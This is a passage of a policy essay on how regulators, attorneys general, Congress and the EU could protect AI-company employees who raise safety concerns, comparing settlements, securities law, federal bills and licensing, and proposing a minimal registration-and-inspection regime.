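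A settlement can go further than any of these state penalties because a company may agree to almost anything to end a case. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission and accepted an independent assessor and a new privacy committee on its board. A similar agreement with an AI developer could require an outside party to oversee how the company handles employees' concerns, as the NRC's order did at Millstone.

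A government lawyer has little to bargain with unless an AI developer has done something illegal. Facebook was accused of breaking an earlier order, but fear among employees is not illegal in itself. The outcome also depends on how badly the company wants to settle. Lau and colleagues describe a more drastic attempt by Florida, which is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, the result would resemble a reactor shutdown, but only for one company.

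Securities law can apply to how a company handles workplace complaints. In 2023, the video game company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million after the SEC found that it had no adequate system for collecting and analysing employees' complaints of workplace misconduct. The SEC reasoned that the company could not tell investors about its risks if its executives did not know about the complaints. The agency also objected to the company's separation agreements, which, much like Holtec's, required former employees to tell the company if the SEC asked them for information.

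The same reasoning would apply to a publicly traded AI company that tells investors how it manages catastrophic risk. If safety staff are afraid to report problems, its executives may not know whether those statements are true. But the duty to maintain such disclosure systems applies mainly to public companies and is meant to inform investors. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented in the Activision case, objecting that the same reasoning could extend to almost any internal information. A less ambitious commission could stop bringing such cases.

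Another route is an existing law that protects federal contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It covers reports to certain officials and to managers responsible for investigating. Staff at an AI company with a federal contract may therefore have some protection, though a court might hesitate to apply it to work unrelated to the contract.

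An agency could also write the duty into its contracts and require a yearly survey, with an outside overseer if the results were poor. A company that refused could lose the contract and, for serious misconduct, be barred from new ones, usually for up to three years. The threat is credible only if the agency can do without the model. But contract terms can also weaken protection, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

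### OpenAI's undertakings and the White House accord

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware unusual influence over it. They declined to object to its October 2025 restructuring after it made a series of commitments. The nonprofit kept control of the company and kept a safety and security committee that can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. On safety questions, the business's directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

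This is closer to a licence than anything in SB 53, but the power to halt a release belongs to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation. The attorneys general can go to court if the company breaks its commitments, but they don't run an inspection program, and none of the commitments sets a workplace standard. The approach also can't be copied at a company that has always been an ordinary business.

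The White House accord covers more companies. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, participating companies promise to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors, and let an independent committee examine the auditors' findings. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, the White House body working on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

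Auditors with broad access could learn a lot about whether employees speak freely, if they were told to ask. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored an auditor's finding would not break the law. It might face legal trouble only if it had told the public or investors that it was complying. Political support may not last either, since Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier the same month.

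Voluntary agreements can also expose companies to antitrust claims. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow development, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action claiming that four developers had broken antitrust law by coordinating. An agreement to protect employees is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, but a statute imposing the same duty on all companies would reduce the risk further.

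The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked Senate leaders for more in a 16 September letter, which many other organisations also signed. The group argued that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards, set by the government rather than the companies. It left whistleblower protections out of its minimum demands and listed them among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". This ordering is risky, because government-set standards work better when employees can report that their company is ignoring them.

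### What Europe can do

The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The office can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

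These powers weaken the claim that nobody can do to an AI company what the NRC does to a utility, but they are less useful for enforcing workplace duties. Under the Code of Practice, signatories commit to a healthy risk culture and, as METR notes, to telling workers each year about their whistleblower policy. The office could treat a breach of these commitments as a sign that a company is not managing its risks properly. But the Code gives examples of a healthy culture rather than requirements, and the office would probably be reluctant to withdraw a widely used model because employees in California were afraid of their managers.

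### The federal bills and the dispute over state law

Two House plans from late 2026, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would let federal officials block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

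The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows what such enforcement might look like. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce it. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a developer's activities.

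That daily penalty is close in dollars to the daily cost of an idle reactor, but it is less than 2 percent of daily revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. A penalty set as a share of revenue would keep its force as companies grow.

An emergency order would stop a dangerous activity, but a regulator would also need the power to order corrections inside the company, such as reopening a concern that managers had wrongly closed. Emergency powers also depend on employees, who will often be the first to recognise an imminent catastrophe. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the federal proposals and a set of recommendations that California released in November for assuming that someone will recognise one.

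The July bill handled this badly. Unlike the June discussion draft, it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

That omission mattered more because the bill would also have overridden some state laws. The sponsors had narrowed the June draft's block on state AI laws to cover only laws on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addresses. According to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the change left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement to the states and won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

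The narrower wording would not have helped safety staff at frontier developers, because SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers catastrophic risk specifically. If a court had found that chapter overridden, those employees would have lost its protection for reporting dangers, and the same bill would have given them nothing in return, though the general state whistleblower laws would probably have survived. None of the three bills from early December overrides stronger state laws, which removes this danger for now.

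Policymakers and commentators still disagree about whether Congress or the states should act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, should control AI because it is so central to national security and foreign relations. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

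There is a good case for a single national rule on technical standards, since a company cannot easily test the same model in several incompatible ways. The case is much weaker for rules against retaliation. Employers already face different whistleblower laws in different states, and a company can obey all of them by not punishing anyone who reports a danger. Congress could set a national minimum of protection for employees and let states go further.

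The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and it considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

### Whether to license developers

The first argument for licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. To collect a penalty, the government must show that a company broke a rule, and a company with good lawyers can contest that for years. An applicant for a licence must show that it is fit to hold one. A regulator could therefore refuse a licence to a company whose employees were afraid to raise concerns, even if it could not prove retaliation. It could also attach conditions to the licence, such as an employee concerns program, and bar managers who had retaliated against employees from doing safety work.

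Licensing also makes the regulator's opinion matter before anything has gone wrong. An AI company that needs permission for its next model has a reason to answer questions about its staff promptly and in full. If no licence is required, the company may pass the same questions to its legal department, which has good reason to delay.

However, a licensing agency has to know what makes a developer safe. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they respond too early, and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 deals with this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices and collecting evidence about the results. A licence issued on poor criteria could give the public false confidence, and large companies would bear the cost and delay of licensing more easily than new ones.

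Licensing would also give an administration great power over a few companies. Officials who can hold up a release could do so because a company had criticised the president or refused a military contract. Employees might suffer too, because a researcher who reported a problem could not be sure that officials would use the report only for safety.

Suspending a licence may be too severe a response, especially to workplace problems. When a reactor stops, other power stations can usually make up the difference. Suspending a developer that hundreds of millions of people rely on would cause immediate disruption. Few officials would risk that over poor staff survey results, and companies would know it. Employees might also become more afraid to report problems, since colleagues whose shares had lost value would know or guess whom to blame.

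Protecting employees is therefore not a sufficient reason to license frontier developers. But a legislator who supports licensing because the models themselves are dangerous can reasonably add workplace conditions. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, and one condition would suit it well without adding much burden: the company would have to list, under oath, every unresolved safety concern its staff had raised about that model. Managers would then have a reason to deal with concerns before applying, and hiding one would be a separate offence.

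Requiring approval before release would still miss a model that the company uses only internally. Some of the worst risks may arise during training and testing, so employees need protection long before any release.

### A minimal regime without a licence

A legislature could get much of what the NRC achieved with four provisions.

1. **A duty in the statute.** Each large developer would have to maintain a workplace where employees, contractors and outside evaluators can raise safety concerns without fear, and would have to examine those concerns. Breaching this general duty would not lead directly to a fine, because officials could too easily disagree about whether people are afraid. Retaliation, false answers and disobeying an order would.
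2. **Registration.** From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The agency has no general power to refuse a properly completed statement, so this is not a licence. A workplace regime could add figures on safety concerns to the statement. The penalty that both states have set for not filing, $1,000 a day, would have to rise sharply.
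3. **Inspection.** The regulator could demand sworn answers, read concern files, run a common staff survey and interview employees without their managers.
4. **Orders for independent oversight.** If a company failed to correct a serious problem, the regulator could make it hire an approved overseer, who would report to the company and the regulator at the same time.

The last power needs limits, or companies would make the same complaint about subjective judgments that the nuclear industry made in 1997. The statute could require at least two separate signs of trouble before the regulator uses this power, such as a finding of retaliation, a poor survey result in a safety team, or serious concerns that the company closed without examining. The company could appeal to a court within a fixed time, and the order would lapse after a year unless the regulator justified renewing it.

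At the invented developer whose testers were afraid to speak, 30 of the 40 people who test for dangerous capabilities said in the survey that they would not raise a concern. The regulator asks for an explanation under oath within 30 days, and the company blames a recent reorganisation. Inspectors then read the team's files and find that managers closed three serious concerns without asking anyone to repeat the tests. The regulator now has two signs of trouble and can order oversight without proving that anyone was punished.

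If the company refused to comply, a court could impose a daily penalty of, say, 5 percent of its average daily revenue. That would be about $68,000 a day for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million and $2.7 million a day for one with $20 billion. Over 90 days, the larger company would owe almost $250 million, so it would probably let the overseer in long before then.

### How the regime could fail

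The first risk is that the regulator cannot hire people who understand the technology. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The experts are also mobile. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

A workplace regulator needs fewer such experts than an agency that approves models. Much of its work is to find out whether a company examined a concern, who did so, and what happened to the person who raised it. Investigators, employment lawyers and survey specialists can do that, and the office could hire technical experts when a case depended on a disputed test. If it employed 30 people at $300,000 each per year, including overheads, it would cost $9 million a year, or $900,000 for each of ten developers. New York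 and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. This arrangement is weakest in an emergency, when the office might need an expert opinion within hours and find that every good candidate worked for a developer.

Political pressure is a harder problem. A president could appoint a regulator who inspected no companies, or only those that had caused offence. Congress can reduce the damage by letting several authorities enforce the same duty. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends shared enforcement with state attorneys general on the grounds that it keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Congress could also make some steps automatic, such as the annual survey and publication of its results. Employees should keep their own right to sue, so that they still have a remedy if the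 regulator is passive.

State attorneys general are politicians too, and several could pursue the same unpopular company at once. Allowing only one authority to order oversight at a time would prevent overlapping orders, but it would not protect a company from an attorney general seeking publicity. That is one reason to require a court to confirm the order.

The last risk is that a developer relocates staff to avoid the law. METR describes SB 53's whistleblower protections as covering employees based in California. A developer could therefore move its safety team to another state and keep selling to Californians. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a company could escape it only by giving up its users there. A federal duty should follow New York's approach and cover everyone who works on a registered developer's models, wherever they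 are based.

A company could not escape the duty by moving abroad unless it gave up its American customers, because the duty would apply to the model wherever the company was based. Moving only the safety team abroad would be easier. American courts have often refused to apply whistleblower laws outside the country unless Congress clearly extended them, so the statute should say that it covers those employees. Even then, a researcher in London or Singapore might struggle to enforce an order for reinstatement. The regulator could still question the American parent company about the dismissal and penalise it for a false answer.
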